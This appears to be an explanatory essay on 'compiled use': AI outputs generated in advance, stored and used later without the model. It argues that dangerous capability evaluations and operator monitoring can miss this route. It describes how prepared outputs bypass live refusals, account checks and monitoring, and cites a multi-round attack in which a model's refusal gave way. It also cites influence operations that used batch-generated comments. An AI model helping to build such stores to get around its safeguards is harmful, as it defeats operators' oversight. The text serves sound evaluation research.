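# How dangerous capability evaluations can miss model outputs prepared in advance

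## What capability evaluations test, and what it means to use outputs later

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and some governments and outside groups run their own. The results inform decisions about who may use the model and which safeguards it needs, such as training to refuse harmful requests, filters, account checks and bans. Several large developers have also published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards.

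In dangerous capability evaluations, evaluators nearly always picture a person working with a running model, asking questions, reading the answers and asking again. But a model's outputs are mostly text, which can be saved. Someone can put thousands of questions to a model in March, check the answers, throw out the bad ones and give the rest to someone else, who works from them in June without an account or an internet connection. Whether tests designed around a live conversation also cover this saved text depends on what each kind of test measures and on what exactly counts as using outputs later.

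### Four kinds of test

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists the forms of capability evaluation that Google DeepMind recognises: multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions with a human grader, agent tasks and human uplift trials. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, also includes red-teaming, in which people play the attacker. Together, the two lists cover question sets, agent tasks, expert red-teaming and uplift trials.

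In a question-set evaluation, the evaluator gives the model a series of questions and grades each answer against a key or a rubric. There is no particular user. Shah and colleagues justify the method by positing that a model's score on multiple-choice questions correlates with the knowledge it could convey to somebody who wanted it. The test lasts as long as the model takes to answer, and the evaluator decides how much computing the model can use per question. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which combines text and images. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from 2026, scored 0.58 on it, while the experts who took the test for comparison averaged 0.221.

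In an agent task, the evaluator gives the model a goal, some tools and an explicit budget, and the model works through the steps by itself. The task represents a user who types an instruction and comes back later for the result. In one task that Anthropic ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, the model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, and must predict the scores of other sequences and propose new ones that score highly. Anthropic allowed two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (a token is a piece of text, a little shorter than a word), and ran eight attempts per model. Dyno had given the same problem to 57 human specialists and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it.

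In expert red-teaming, a person again works with the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes these exercises as "dynamic, adversarial, and interactive". In Anthropic's version, specialists developed harmful scenarios with a copy of the model that rarely refuses, then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could supply). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0, which suggests that the rating depends considerably on the rater. In a related exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked in teams with people skilled at using language models, and had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Seven of the nine participants judged the task impossible without the model.

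Red-teamers' budgets can also limit attempts instead of hours. For its tests of resistance to manipulation, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contrasts a fixed list of hostile prompts with automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies. The attackers get a budget of *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

A human uplift trial is an experiment in the ordinary scientific sense. Uplift means how much better people do at a task with a model's help than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions: people working with their usual tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model through the interface they would have in real life. They propose the ratio

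U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

so that U = 1 means no help and U = 5 a fivefold improvement. If the people without the model score zero, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a flag that a new capability has appeared. The imagined user is the participant, often a novice, and the budget is the participant's time. Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to vary the conditions most likely to raise uplift, among them practice with the model, extra computing and chances to learn over repeated sessions. Every one of these concerns a participant who has a model to talk to. None of the three conditions gives people a file of the model's earlier answers and no model.

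### From a low score to a decision

Developers need an argument to draw conclusions from these tests, and Shah and colleagues set out theirs in steps. They start with threat modelling, which describes plausible routes to severe harm and the people who might take them. They then define a capability threshold as a level of ability at which *access to the model* would significantly increase an actor's power to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools. Because carrying out the harmful activity itself would be unethical, evaluators choose proxy tasks that they believe closely track the required abilities. They then try to get the model's best performance on those tasks through better prompts, extra training or more computing power, a step known as elicitation. If the model still does badly, the developer argues that it lacks the capability, that misuse is therefore implausible, and that no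 mitigations are required. Shah and colleagues call the written form of this argument an inability safety case.

These evaluations depend heavily on elicitation. Shah and colleagues say evaluators should enhance a model about as much as a motivated bad actor would, but they concede that there is always some further way to improve its score, so the right amount of effort remains an open question. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can show that a model has a capability, but that failing a task is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. In one benchmark they cite, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better working routine, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% over several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude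 that, for misuse, evaluators can infer inability from failure only if they are better than attackers at finding what the model can do.

Stored outputs complicate this argument in two ways. First, a person saving outputs for later can run the model for months and keep one answer in ten, so a motivated bad actor's effort may far exceed any two-hour limit. The standard Shah and colleagues set can account for this if evaluators match that effort. Second, their threshold is harder to apply to people who receive only the saved outputs, because it concerns what happens when an actor gains access to the model. These people never gain that access, but they may still become more able to do harm.

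Other evaluators also include access in their definitions. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, ask companies to test models both without safeguards and with them. The first test estimates the harm an adversary could do with unrestricted access, and the second estimates the harm an adversary could do when interacting with a restricted model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades the access that outside evaluators might receive, from querying a model and observing its outputs to seeing and changing its internal states. It also warns that an evaluation's findings, such as newly discovered vulnerabilities, could aid misuse if they were stored badly or leaked, a risk that comes from a document rather than from access to the model.

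Developers do not always reason from low scores in the way Google DeepMind describes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a relative version, in which a developer infers a new model's relative risk by checking whether it scores consistently lower than a model already assessed. In the *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI applied its stronger biological safeguards but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic accepted that Claude Mythos 5.1 may have crossed its threshold for help with known biological weapons, but denied that the model had crossed the higher threshold, for helping a well-resourced team with novel weapons. That denial is the most consequential negative finding in Anthropic's document. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment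 of the public evidence, it rests mostly on the model's failures when red-teamers worked with it live: poor strategic judgement, a lack of expert-level ideas, and badly calibrated advice.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a framework that states its assumptions more fully than most. It defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to advance an adversary along a misuse path, which it describes as "the sequence of steps that converts API access into a harmful outcome". (An API lets software send requests to a company's model.) The framework assumes an adversary who has general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field and no laboratory, and who can query a commercial model repeatedly and at length. It excludes long-running autonomous agents, attacks on the surrounding software and actual harm after deployment.

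Their threat model assumes repeated querying, but only part of their measurement involves it. A bank of 3,773 multiple-choice questions measures knowledge. A set of 298 scenarios, each a five-round dialogue with an automated attacker, measures how well the model's refusals hold up. Another 200 single queries measure how usable the harmful answers are when the model does give them. The dialogues can reveal failures that a single query would miss. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused one hazardous request in the first round but had answered it in full by the fifth. Those five rounds were needed only to produce the answer, and someone who reads it later doesn't have to query the model at all.

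The arithmetic that Jin and colleagues use for the single queries shows how a sensible average for live use can mislead about a store. Their expected harm per query is

EH = (1 − RR) × H_cond

where RR is the share of queries that end with no compliant answer and H_cond is the average severity, from 0 to 100, of the answers the model does give. Take invented numbers: a model complies with one query in ten, and those answers average 50. Expected harm is then 5, a reassuring figure for somebody who asks one question. A file that holds only the compliant answers averages 50. Refusals still count for something, because each leaves a gap in the file, and Jin and colleagues deserve credit for reporting the two factors separately, so that a reader can see the 50 as well as the 5.

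The adversary in Jin and colleagues' threat model is a non-expert, but the questions come from expert-written benchmarks and the attack plan from prepared templates. They acknowledge that they are therefore measuring a non-expert with structured help. The test already includes part of the division of labour that matters for stored outputs, but it leaves out the case where somebody also prepares the answers.

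### A definition of compiled use

In live use, a person or program calls the model during the task. Compiled use has two phases. In the generation phase, somebody runs the model and saves its outputs, preferably after checking them. In the use phase, somebody does the task with the saved material, called the output store, without calling the model that produced it. The preparer fills the store and the end user works from it. They may be the same person or strangers. Coverage is the share of the questions arising in the task that the store can answer. If repairing a bicycle raises forty questions and the store answers thirty, coverage is 75%.

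The definition of compiled use sets no minimum for the size of the store of outputs or the delay before they are used. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe, prints it and cooks from the printout without consulting the chatbot again is engaging in compiled use on a very small scale. The practice is therefore ordinary, and it becomes interesting for evaluation when the store is large, when somebody competent has checked it, or when it is passed to someone else.

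The name "compiled use" comes from software. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies office systems in which a language model writes a program once, the program passes checks for security, syntax, execution and accuracy, and ordinary computers then run it repeatedly. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) describes a similar design, but its purpose is to keep an organisation's data away from the model, which writes code without receiving the data. Compiled use in general is also one-way, in that whoever operates the model may see the generation phase but sees nothing of what the end user does afterwards.

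Stores of model outputs come in at least four kinds, which fail in different ways. Suppose a volunteer bicycle workshop uses a model over the winter to prepare for the summer, when the volunteers will work in a field with no signal.

It might save several hundred answers to expected questions, filed by symptom. These fail when a customer has a problem that nobody foresaw, or when the volunteer cannot find the right entry.

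The saved outputs might be finished texts or programs, such as a safety leaflet or a small calculator for bicycle spoke lengths. The end user does not need to understand how they work. But they fail when circumstances change. For example, a leaflet about rim brakes does not help someone whose bicycle has disc brakes.

The model might save a single discovered fact or method, such as the fact that a part still on sale fits a hub that went out of production decades ago. The model may have needed a long search through catalogues to find this, but the result fits in a short note. Coverage hardly matters, because the task had one hard question and the note answers it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems. A description of such a flaw is a store of this kind.

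Lastly, the workshop might save a plan with branches. The volunteer adjusts the cable if the chain slips, measures the chain if it still slips, and replaces the chain and looks at the sprockets if the chain is worn. This partly imitates a conversation, because each step depends on the result of the last. The plan fails at the first result for which the preparer wrote no branch.

### Which tests already resemble a store

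Expert red-teaming and uplift trials are interactive: a person reads what the model writes and replies to it. Question sets are not interactive. In agent tasks the model interacts with its tools, sometimes for hours, and no person interacts with the model. (Some hybrids exist, such as the five-round dialogues in FUSE, where a program plays the person.)

A completed question set is close to the raw material for a store of prepared answers. GPT-5.5, for example, produced 1,835 answers on the chemistry half of the FUSE bank, and 79.5% of them were right. But examiners choose questions that distinguish between models, while an end user needs the questions that a particular task will raise. Only 304 of the 3,773 items in the full bank concern specific hazards, and the rest are background science. Nor did anyone test whether a person could find the right answer in the file and act on it. A question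 set therefore gives evidence about the accuracy of a possible store, but almost none about its coverage or usefulness.

Agent tasks come closer still to testing what can be prepared for later use when the grader scores a finished product. In the RNA task, graders scored the model's predictions and proposed sequences, both of which were complete once the model wrote them down. The score is direct evidence about what a preparer could store with two hours and a million tokens. It leaves open what the same preparer could do with a hundred times those resources.

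The interactive tests can miss a different case, in which one person questions the model and another uses its outputs. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, asks evaluators to name the actor, the resources that actor already has and the obstacle that the model removes. This is good advice, but it assumes that the actor who questions the model also acts on its answers. Anthropic's red-teamers observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while users who did not tended to carry them forward. In compiled use, an expert can challenge the model beforehand and give a novice the corrected version. Neither a trial with novices nor an exercise with experts would test this combination. How concerning it is depends on how much the expert could have written without a model, which neither design measures.

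No preprint posted since June 2025 appears to discuss this gap under its own name, though blog posts or forum discussions may. Work on caching, program generation and safety testing covers parts of it separately.

### Hard cases

Whether a given arrangement counts as compiled use is sometimes unclear, usually because a second model is involved.

In *The Brain That Goes Quiet*, Jo (2026) had a large model read seventeen documents and write 563 checked entries into a store. The large model is then switched off. On an ordinary laptop, a search routine finds the entry that fits a question, a fixed program produces the answer line, and a small model of about one billion parameters delivers it to the user. This is compiled use of the large model and live use of the small one. The definition therefore has to name the model, which mostly settles whether a case like this counts as compiled or live.

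When a small model answers from a large model's saved outputs, part of the answer may be the small model's own work. Jo wanted the small model to recite the saved answer, but it did not always do so. It reproduced the answer exactly in all nine runs when the text followed a plain marker, but in none of nine when the same words were inside quotation marks or a common data format. In one repetitive passage it changed "VRAM slack" to "RAM slack", which refers to a different kind of memory. Other systems reword saved answers on purpose. *LLMProxy* (Martin, Bin Faisal and colleagues, 2024) matches new questions to saved ones by meaning, so "Tell me about Philadelphia" and a reworded version can share an entry, and it lets a cheaper model adapt saved material to questions it does not quite fit. The less a question resembles the saved one, the more of the answer comes from the cheaper model. An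 evaluator can measure each model's contribution by giving the small model the same task with and without the store. If it succeeds only with the store, the large model's earlier work made the difference. Some systems, such as the one in *Accelerating LLM Inference with Precomputed Query Storage* (2025), send a question to the large model when no entry matches, and those questions count as live use.

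The same rule applies to an agent's saved notes. If an agent writes notes on Monday and the same model reads them on Tuesday, Tuesday's work is live use that builds on earlier work. If a person reads them and no model runs, it is compiled use. Anthropic combined the two in a second version of the RNA task. It gave each model eight reports from attempts by an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, with their scores, and told it to improve on them. This is compiled use of Mythos Preview and live use of the model under test, and it is the closest of Anthropic's biological tests to an evaluation of a store. However, the results can't show how much the reports helped, because Anthropic also raised the limits to 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens. There is also no human comparison because, as Anthropic points out, the human specialists didn't see any earlier attempts.

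A program that calls a model as it runs is a clearer case, although the definition used here is stricter than the one it borrows from. Trooskens and colleagues tested their approach on 400 tasks in which the system had to pick the right software function and fill in its inputs, and it completed 96% of them with no model call at run time. On 5,680 invoices, many of them poor scans, the program had to call a model to read individual fields. They count both as compiled because fixed code decides what happens next. For judging safeguards, the invoice processing counts as live use, because at each call the company that operates the model can refuse, keep a record or close the account. Malware that calls a model while it runs is live use for the same reason. The rest of such a program may well be compiled, and an evaluator would have to ask how much it could do without those calls.

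Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It technically fits the definition, because somebody generated and saved the teacher's outputs earlier and nobody calls the teacher during the task. But the end user has a model rather than a collection of answers. If the bicycle workshop trained a student on several hundred answers about chains and gears, the student might give a decent answer about a brake that none of them mentions, or a confident and wrong one. Nobody could tell which by reading the training material. Jo notes that distillation moves a large model's behaviour into a small model's weights, whereas a store stays outside the model, where a person can inspect and correct each entry. Coverage therefore can't mean the same thing for a student as for a store, since a student has no entries to check questions against.

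Distillation is therefore a boundary case. It starts with the same bulk collection of outputs as building a store for later use, so the distillation campaigns that developers try to detect are evidence about what monitoring can detect. The outputs are then used to train a new model, which is used live. That model may have no safeguards of its own, but evaluators can at least run all four kinds of test on it if they can get access to it.

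## How much of a model's work can be done in advance

Unlike a student model, an output store cannot attempt a question that nobody prepared for. How much of its model's work a store can do therefore depends mostly on which questions a task raises and how often each one comes up.

### Common questions and rare ones

Since some questions arise far more often than others, an exact definition of coverage has to weight each one by its probability. Magarshak (2026), in *Probabilistic Language Tries*, a theoretical paper on reusing model outputs, ranks the possible questions from the most likely to the least, with probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on. A store that holds the K likeliest questions then has coverage

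C = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K

Magarshak also considers questions that follow Zipf's law, in which the second most common question is asked half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. If 10,000 possible questions follow this pattern exactly, the 10 most common make up 30% of everything people ask, the top 100 make up 53%, and the top 1,000 make up 76%. The preparer needs about 6,100 entries to cover 95%. If all 10,000 questions were equally likely, 100 entries would cover 1%.

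Preparing answers to rare questions is impractical because each takes as much work as an answer to a common question but is needed far less often. In this example, the most common question comes up about once in ten, and the thousandth most common about once in 9,800. Coverage also doesn't measure how important each question is, so a store might cover 95% of what people ask and still lack the one answer the task requires.

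Whoever prepares answers in advance has to guess what people will ask, and a model can help. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Precomputed Query Storage* describes StorInfer, a system in which a language model reads a set of documents and writes questions that a reader might ask about them. The program shows the model its recent questions to discourage repetition, discards near-duplicates, and makes the model's output more random when duplicates pile up. The model then answers every question. When a real question arrives, StorInfer finds the most similar saved question and returns its answer if the similarity score reaches a threshold.

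The developers tested 150,000 saved pairs on three standard sets of questions about documents. The pairs took up 830 MB, nearly all of it for the search index. The answers and their labels took up 20 MB. A lookup took about 0.02 seconds, on average 8.6 times faster than running the model. But the saved pairs answered only 22.5% of the questions in one set, 11% in another and 8% in the third, so they cut the average wait by 17.3%, 8.8% and 7.5%.

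These hit rates depend on how close a match the system requires. With a looser threshold, the store answered 93% of the first set instead of 22.5%, but its answers' overlap with the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.570 to 0.389. The model that wrote the store scored 0.589 when it ran live. A live model about an eighth of its size scored 0.307, lower than even the loosely matched answers. A preparer can push coverage close to 100% by accepting poor matches, so anyone who reports a store's coverage should also report its accuracy at the same threshold.

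One person's questions are hard to collect in advance because individuals seldom repeat themselves. *PerCache* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2026) describes a phone assistant that answers questions about its owner's emails and conversations. Among one volunteer's questions about emails, only one closely resembled an earlier question. The assistant therefore uses the owner's data and past questions to predict new questions while the phone is idle, and saves the answers. It cut the average wait by up to 63.5% compared with the best rival system. Part of that gain came from saved intermediate calculations, which are useful only when the model runs.

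### When preparation pays

Preparing an answer costs something whether or not anybody uses it. If P is the cost of generating and checking the store, and c is the cost of one live answer, preparation pays when the number of later uses, n, is large enough that

n > P / c

In a hypothetical example, a model generates fifty answers in advance at one cent each, and a heating engineer charges $60 to check them. The preparation cost, P, is then $60.50. If a live answer also costs one cent, the stored answers pay for themselves after 6,050 lookups, or after 50 without the engineer.

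The rule counts only the questions that the store can answer, so people have to ask more questions when coverage is low. In StorInfer, for example, generating each pair took between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds on one H100, a graphics processor for data centres, or 12.5 to 25 hours for the whole store. On the questions where the store did best, it saved an average of 0.018 seconds per question. At that rate, users would have to ask about 2.5 million questions before the time saved matched even the 12.5 hours. The developers wanted quick answers rather than less computing overall, so they would not count this as a failure.

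For compiled use, the price of a query is only part of c. A live answer may also require a connection, an account, a wait, or a request that the model does not refuse. Volunteers in a field with no signal can't get a live answer, so a single use may justify preparing the store. A break-even calculation that takes c from a developer's price list will understate the incentive to prepare whenever something other than price limits the end user's access to the model.

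The same reasoning applies to single entries. Magarshak would keep an entry if the probability of needing it, multiplied by the cost of computing it afresh, exceeds the cost of storing it. This rule assumes that somebody can compute a missing answer when it is needed. In compiled use nobody can, so the preparer should replace the computing cost with the end user's loss from not having the answer. Even a question that arises once in 9,800 times may then deserve an entry.

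### Ten steps with a faulty boiler

In many tasks, each question depends on the result of the previous step. Suppose a preparer uses a model to write a fault-finding guide for a household boiler. The guide has ten steps, such as reading the pressure gauge, each with five possible outcomes.

The guide needs 10 × 5 = 50 entries and fits in a booklet if the right advice depends only on the current step and its outcome. If it depends on everything the householder has found so far, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible histories by the tenth step, and each may need its own entry. Entries for the nine earlier steps bring the total to 12,207,030. Guides whose advice depends on the last two or three outcomes fall between these sizes. The table below uses StorInfer's generation speed and assumes that a person needs one minute to check an entry.

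| Advice depends on | Entries | Machine time to generate | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current outcome | 50 | 15–30 seconds | 50 minutes |
| The last two outcomes | 230 | 1–2 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The last three outcomes | 1,030 | 5–10 minutes | about 17 hours |
| All outcomes so far | 12,207,030 | 42–85 days | about 203,000 hours |

Storage is not an obstacle in any of these cases. At StorInfer's average of about 5.5 kB per entry, the largest guide would take up less than 70 GB, which fits on a phone. Generation is also manageable, because many processors can share the work. StorInfer used a small model and short answers, and it would take longer to use a stronger model or to generate several answers to each question and keep the best. Checking is much harder to speed up, since one person would need about a hundred working years to check the largest guide. This limit largely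 disappears where a program can do the checking, as in the office systems that Trooskens and colleagues studied.

The preparer also does not need to cover the whole tree. Suppose that each step has one normal outcome, with a probability of 80%, and four unusual ones at 5% each. Of the 9,765,625 ten-step histories, only 8,441 (less than 0.1%) contain three unusual outcomes or fewer, but 88% of householders would have one of these histories. Allowing a fourth unusual outcome raises the number of histories to 62,201 and the share of householders to 97%. A task that depends on history can therefore still be prepared in advance, unless the outcomes at each step are about equally likely, because then no small set of histories would cover most householders.

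High coverage of each step can still mean modest coverage of the task. If the guide covers 95% of what happens at each step, and the steps are independent, it covers all ten steps about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). With 99% at each step, it covers all ten about 90% of the time. If the task had a hundred steps, 99% at each step would cover all of them only about 37% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. The guide may fail at every step for the same few householders, such as those with unusual boilers, and it could then cover all ten steps for as many as 95% of householders. If every gap fell on a different householder, it would cover all ten steps for 50%. An evaluator who knows only that each step has 95% coverage can therefore conclude that coverage of the whole task is between 50% and 95%. The same holds for other troubleshooting, including in laboratories, though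 few real tasks divide so neatly into steps.

A gap in the guide also need not end the task, because the householder may guess, skip a test or phone an engineer. These percentages count the people who find an entry at every step, which is not the same as the number who end up with a working boiler.

### Stores that cover every question of one kind

Tasks are easiest to prepare for when someone can list the questions, the answers stay true, earlier steps matter little, and the end user can tell which prepared answer applies. Some very large examples come from genetics.

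The AlphaGenome model predicts how changes in DNA affect biological processes. The human genome has about three billion letters, and each can change into three others, so there are about nine billion possible single-letter changes. For *AlphaGenome Atlas*, published on 8 September 2026, Google DeepMind ran the model on all of them and saved the results. The database takes up one petabyte (a million gigabytes) and holds thousands of predictions for each change. Researchers who would otherwise have run the model can search the results in a browser.

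Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter has already applied the stored predictions to the genomes of more than 54,000 people and found 22% more genetic associations in the DNA that does not code for proteins. Although the Atlas has complete coverage, Scientific American describes it as far less accurate than the AlphaFold Database, an earlier store of predicted protein structures. Google DeepMind expanded that database to more than 200 million structures in 2022, when experiments had determined only about 190,000.

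The Atlas covers every single-letter change but no combined effects. There are about 4 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of changes, and a database that described them in the same detail would fill about 4.5 billion petabytes. A researcher can look up two changes separately, but predicting how they interact requires running a model. Google DeepMind offers AlphaGenome itself for academic and commercial use.

Google DeepMind published the predictions of an earlier model, AlphaMissense, without releasing everything needed to make more. AlphaMissense predicts whether swapping one amino acid, a building block of proteins, for another is likely to cause disease. According to *Accurate proteome-wide missense variant effect prediction with AlphaMissense* (2023), the public database covers every possible single swap in human proteins. The model classified 89% of the DNA changes that cause such swaps as likely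 harmless or likely harmful, and the other 11% have an entry but no clear verdict. The documentation for *AlphaMissense* lists the program among the things the company provides, but not the trained weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, and gives no reason for withholding them. Without the weights, nobody can use the released code to predict something that the files leave out. Google DeepMind evidently treats releasing a model's outputs and releasing the model as separate decisions.

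Chess allows an exact count of how much a store leaves out. An endgame tablebase records the result of perfect play from every position with a given small number of pieces. Programs calculate these results by working backwards from checkmate. Because the results are not a model's predictions, they are not evidence of how reliable model outputs are, but they do show how the size of a store grows. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10¹⁶ with eight, about ninety times as many. Complete tables exist for seven pieces, but according to the free chess site Lichess, complete tables for eight are not expected in the foreseeable future.

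Players instead have Lichess' *Op1*, a partial table released in February 2026. It covers eight-piece positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file, except for a few lopsided endings. The positions it covers make up only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach in practical games, because every game starts with eight such pairs of pawns and one often survives. The table takes up about 69 terabytes, and its makers sent it across the Atlantic on three hard drives.

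Op1 also avoids the compounding that reduces the boiler guide's coverage. Until someone captures, the two pawns keep facing each other, so every move leads to another position in the table. A capture leaves seven pieces, for which complete tables exist. A player who reaches an Op1 position therefore has an entry for every later move. More generally, if a preparer can choose a set of situations that no step leads out of, any task that starts in that set is covered to the end.

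Chess suits advance computation because the best move hardly depends on how the players reached the position. The main exception is a rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. One position in Op1, which *Tablebase revelations* (2026) describes, is a win in 584 moves, but only if the players ignore that rule. Lichess marks results that can't be determined from the table alone because of the rule.

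Finding the right entry is easy in genetics and chess, because a DNA change has a location and a letter, and a chess position has a standard notation. It is harder for a householder with a noisy boiler, who has to decide whether the noise counts as banging or gurgling and may end up with an answer that is correct for a different noise. Software has the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues give an example of two questions that their similarity measure places close together: when a presentation rehearsal will take place, and whether its time is given. A saved answer to the first, such as a date and an hour, would answer both, but a saved answer to the second might be just "yes", which doesn't answer the first.

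Saved answers can also become outdated in two ways. The facts may change, as when a manufacturer discontinues a spare part. Or models may improve while the facts stay the same, and the saved answers remain only as good as the model that produced them. For example, the effect of a DNA change will be the same next year, but Google DeepMind calls the Atlas a baseline and expects later models to produce better maps.

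### Preparing for a question nobody can predict

Sometimes a preparer knows the subject of a question but not the question itself. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model gains from working on the subject beforehand. They split mathematics problems into background and a final question. The model wrote notes on the background, then later received the question along with its notes. In one problem, two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a pile, and whoever takes the last token wins. A model can work out which pile sizes favour the second player before it learns that the question is how many such sizes there are up to 2,024.

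With notes prepared in advance, models needed about a fifth as much computing at the time of the question to reach the same accuracy. Longer preparation raised accuracy further, by up to 13% on one set of problems and 18% on another. When ten questions shared the same background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming that computing while a user waits costs ten times as much as computing beforehand.

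The notes helped more when questions were easier to predict from the background, which Lin and colleagues measured by the probability another language model assigned to each question. But on the easier set of problems, models with a large budget at the time of the question did slightly better without the notes, perhaps because the notes contained distracting material. Similarly, in a programming test, the notes helped at small budgets, but models could do better without them at large ones.

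This is live use because the model still runs when the question arrives, but such notes may also help a person. In the token game, the second player wins whenever the pile size leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by five. That rule gives the winner for every pile, so it can replace 2,024 separate entries for a user who can divide by five. Counting entries can therefore understate how much a store helps a capable reader, who can fill some of the gaps alone. Lin and colleagues did not give the notes to people, and a fivefold saving in a model's computing does not show how much a person would gain.

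### A machine that converses by lookup

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a store of recorded conversations. Two people could type only a finite number of different exchanges in an hour, because typing speed and vocabulary are limited. From all of these, a team of programmers records the ones in which one party always replies sensibly. To converse, the machine finds a recorded exchange that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next sentence.

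Block used the machine to argue that sensible behaviour does not prove intelligence. He wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit it displays belongs to its programmers. He compared it with a two-way radio, which also emits sensible replies without any intelligence of its own. But the radio carries each question to the person who answers it, whereas nothing typed into the lookup machine reaches the people who wrote its replies. Compiled use of a model differs from live use in the same way, because the user's questions never reach the model.

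A program that looks up every reply in a prepared table is possible in principle, but the table would not fit in the observable universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limited each of the questioner's remarks to 500 characters and mostly to the 10,000 most common words. This still allows about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ opening remarks. The observable universe contains about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ Planck volumes, a unit far smaller than any atom, so the replies to the first remark would not fit even if each took up only one. For an hour's conversation of about fifty exchanges, the number of entries has more than 17,000 digits.

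McDermott requires Block's table to be complete, without shortcuts. If the questioner gives the name Pradeep, for instance, the program may not save the name as a variable and use the same replies for Michio or Fred. This is a fair demand in an argument about intelligence, but someone preparing outputs in advance doesn't have to meet it. They can write one boiler guide with a blank for the model number, and the guide doesn't have to answer everything a suspicious questioner might type. The size of Block's machine is therefore a reason to doubt that stored outputs could replace a model for every purpose, but it is very little evidence about whether they could replace one for a single task.

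Block also considered the objection that a machine with old recordings could not discuss the latest events in the Middle East. He replied that the programmers could have the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for twenty-five years, or could reprogram it from time to time. The first option would not help a householder whose spare part went out of production last month. Reprogramming would, but if the preparer goes back to the model for new answers, the model's operator has another chance to notice.

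## Harmful outputs that work without the model

In several documented misuses of AI models, people prepared outputs in advance and then used them without the model. Most of the evidence comes from propaganda campaigns, and some comes from malware. Companies that look for security weaknesses to get them fixed have also collected many outputs that attackers could use to do harm.

### Comments written in batches

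An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway public opinion by people who hide their identities. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that OpenAI banned. One group produced comments and images that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other, which OpenAI nicknamed "Tech and Tariffs", criticised American trade and technology policy. Its operators often asked for a specific number of comments at once, with a short character limit and a colloquial tone. Anyone could then post the comments from a social media account without using the model again.

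OpenAI placed the Tech and Tariffs operation in Category One of the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads. Category One operations are on a single platform and show no sign of wider spread. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) cover operations that reached further.

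| Operation and month of report | What ChatGPT wrote | Model needed when posting? | Observed reach | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs (June) | Batches of comments, cartoons | No | Little or no engagement for most posts | 1 |
| Fish Food (February) | Batches of comments, longer posts | No | From 57 to over 150,000 views within one batch | 3, top end |
| Trolling Stone (February) | Batches of comments, short articles | No | Single-digit engagement for typical Facebook posts, some articles on Argentinian news sites | 4, low end |
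| No Bell (February) | Long articles, social media posts | No | Articles on African news sites | 4, low end |
| Burke Institute (August) | Promotional posts, replies to Substack users | Probably, for the replies | Few views for typical posts, 10,000 to 20,000 followers for typical Telegram channels | 3, low end |

In Fish Food, an operation OpenAI links to a Russian network called Rybar, a ChatGPT user asked for seven tweets in one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed came from one with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of a model to write the text. Six tweets are a small sample, but they all came from the same user, model and prompt, so none of those can explain the gap in views.

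None of the six accounts declared a connection to Rybar, and OpenAI could not confirm how the tweets got from the ChatGPT user to the accounts that posted them. Fish Food may therefore be a real case in which the preparer and the end users were different people.

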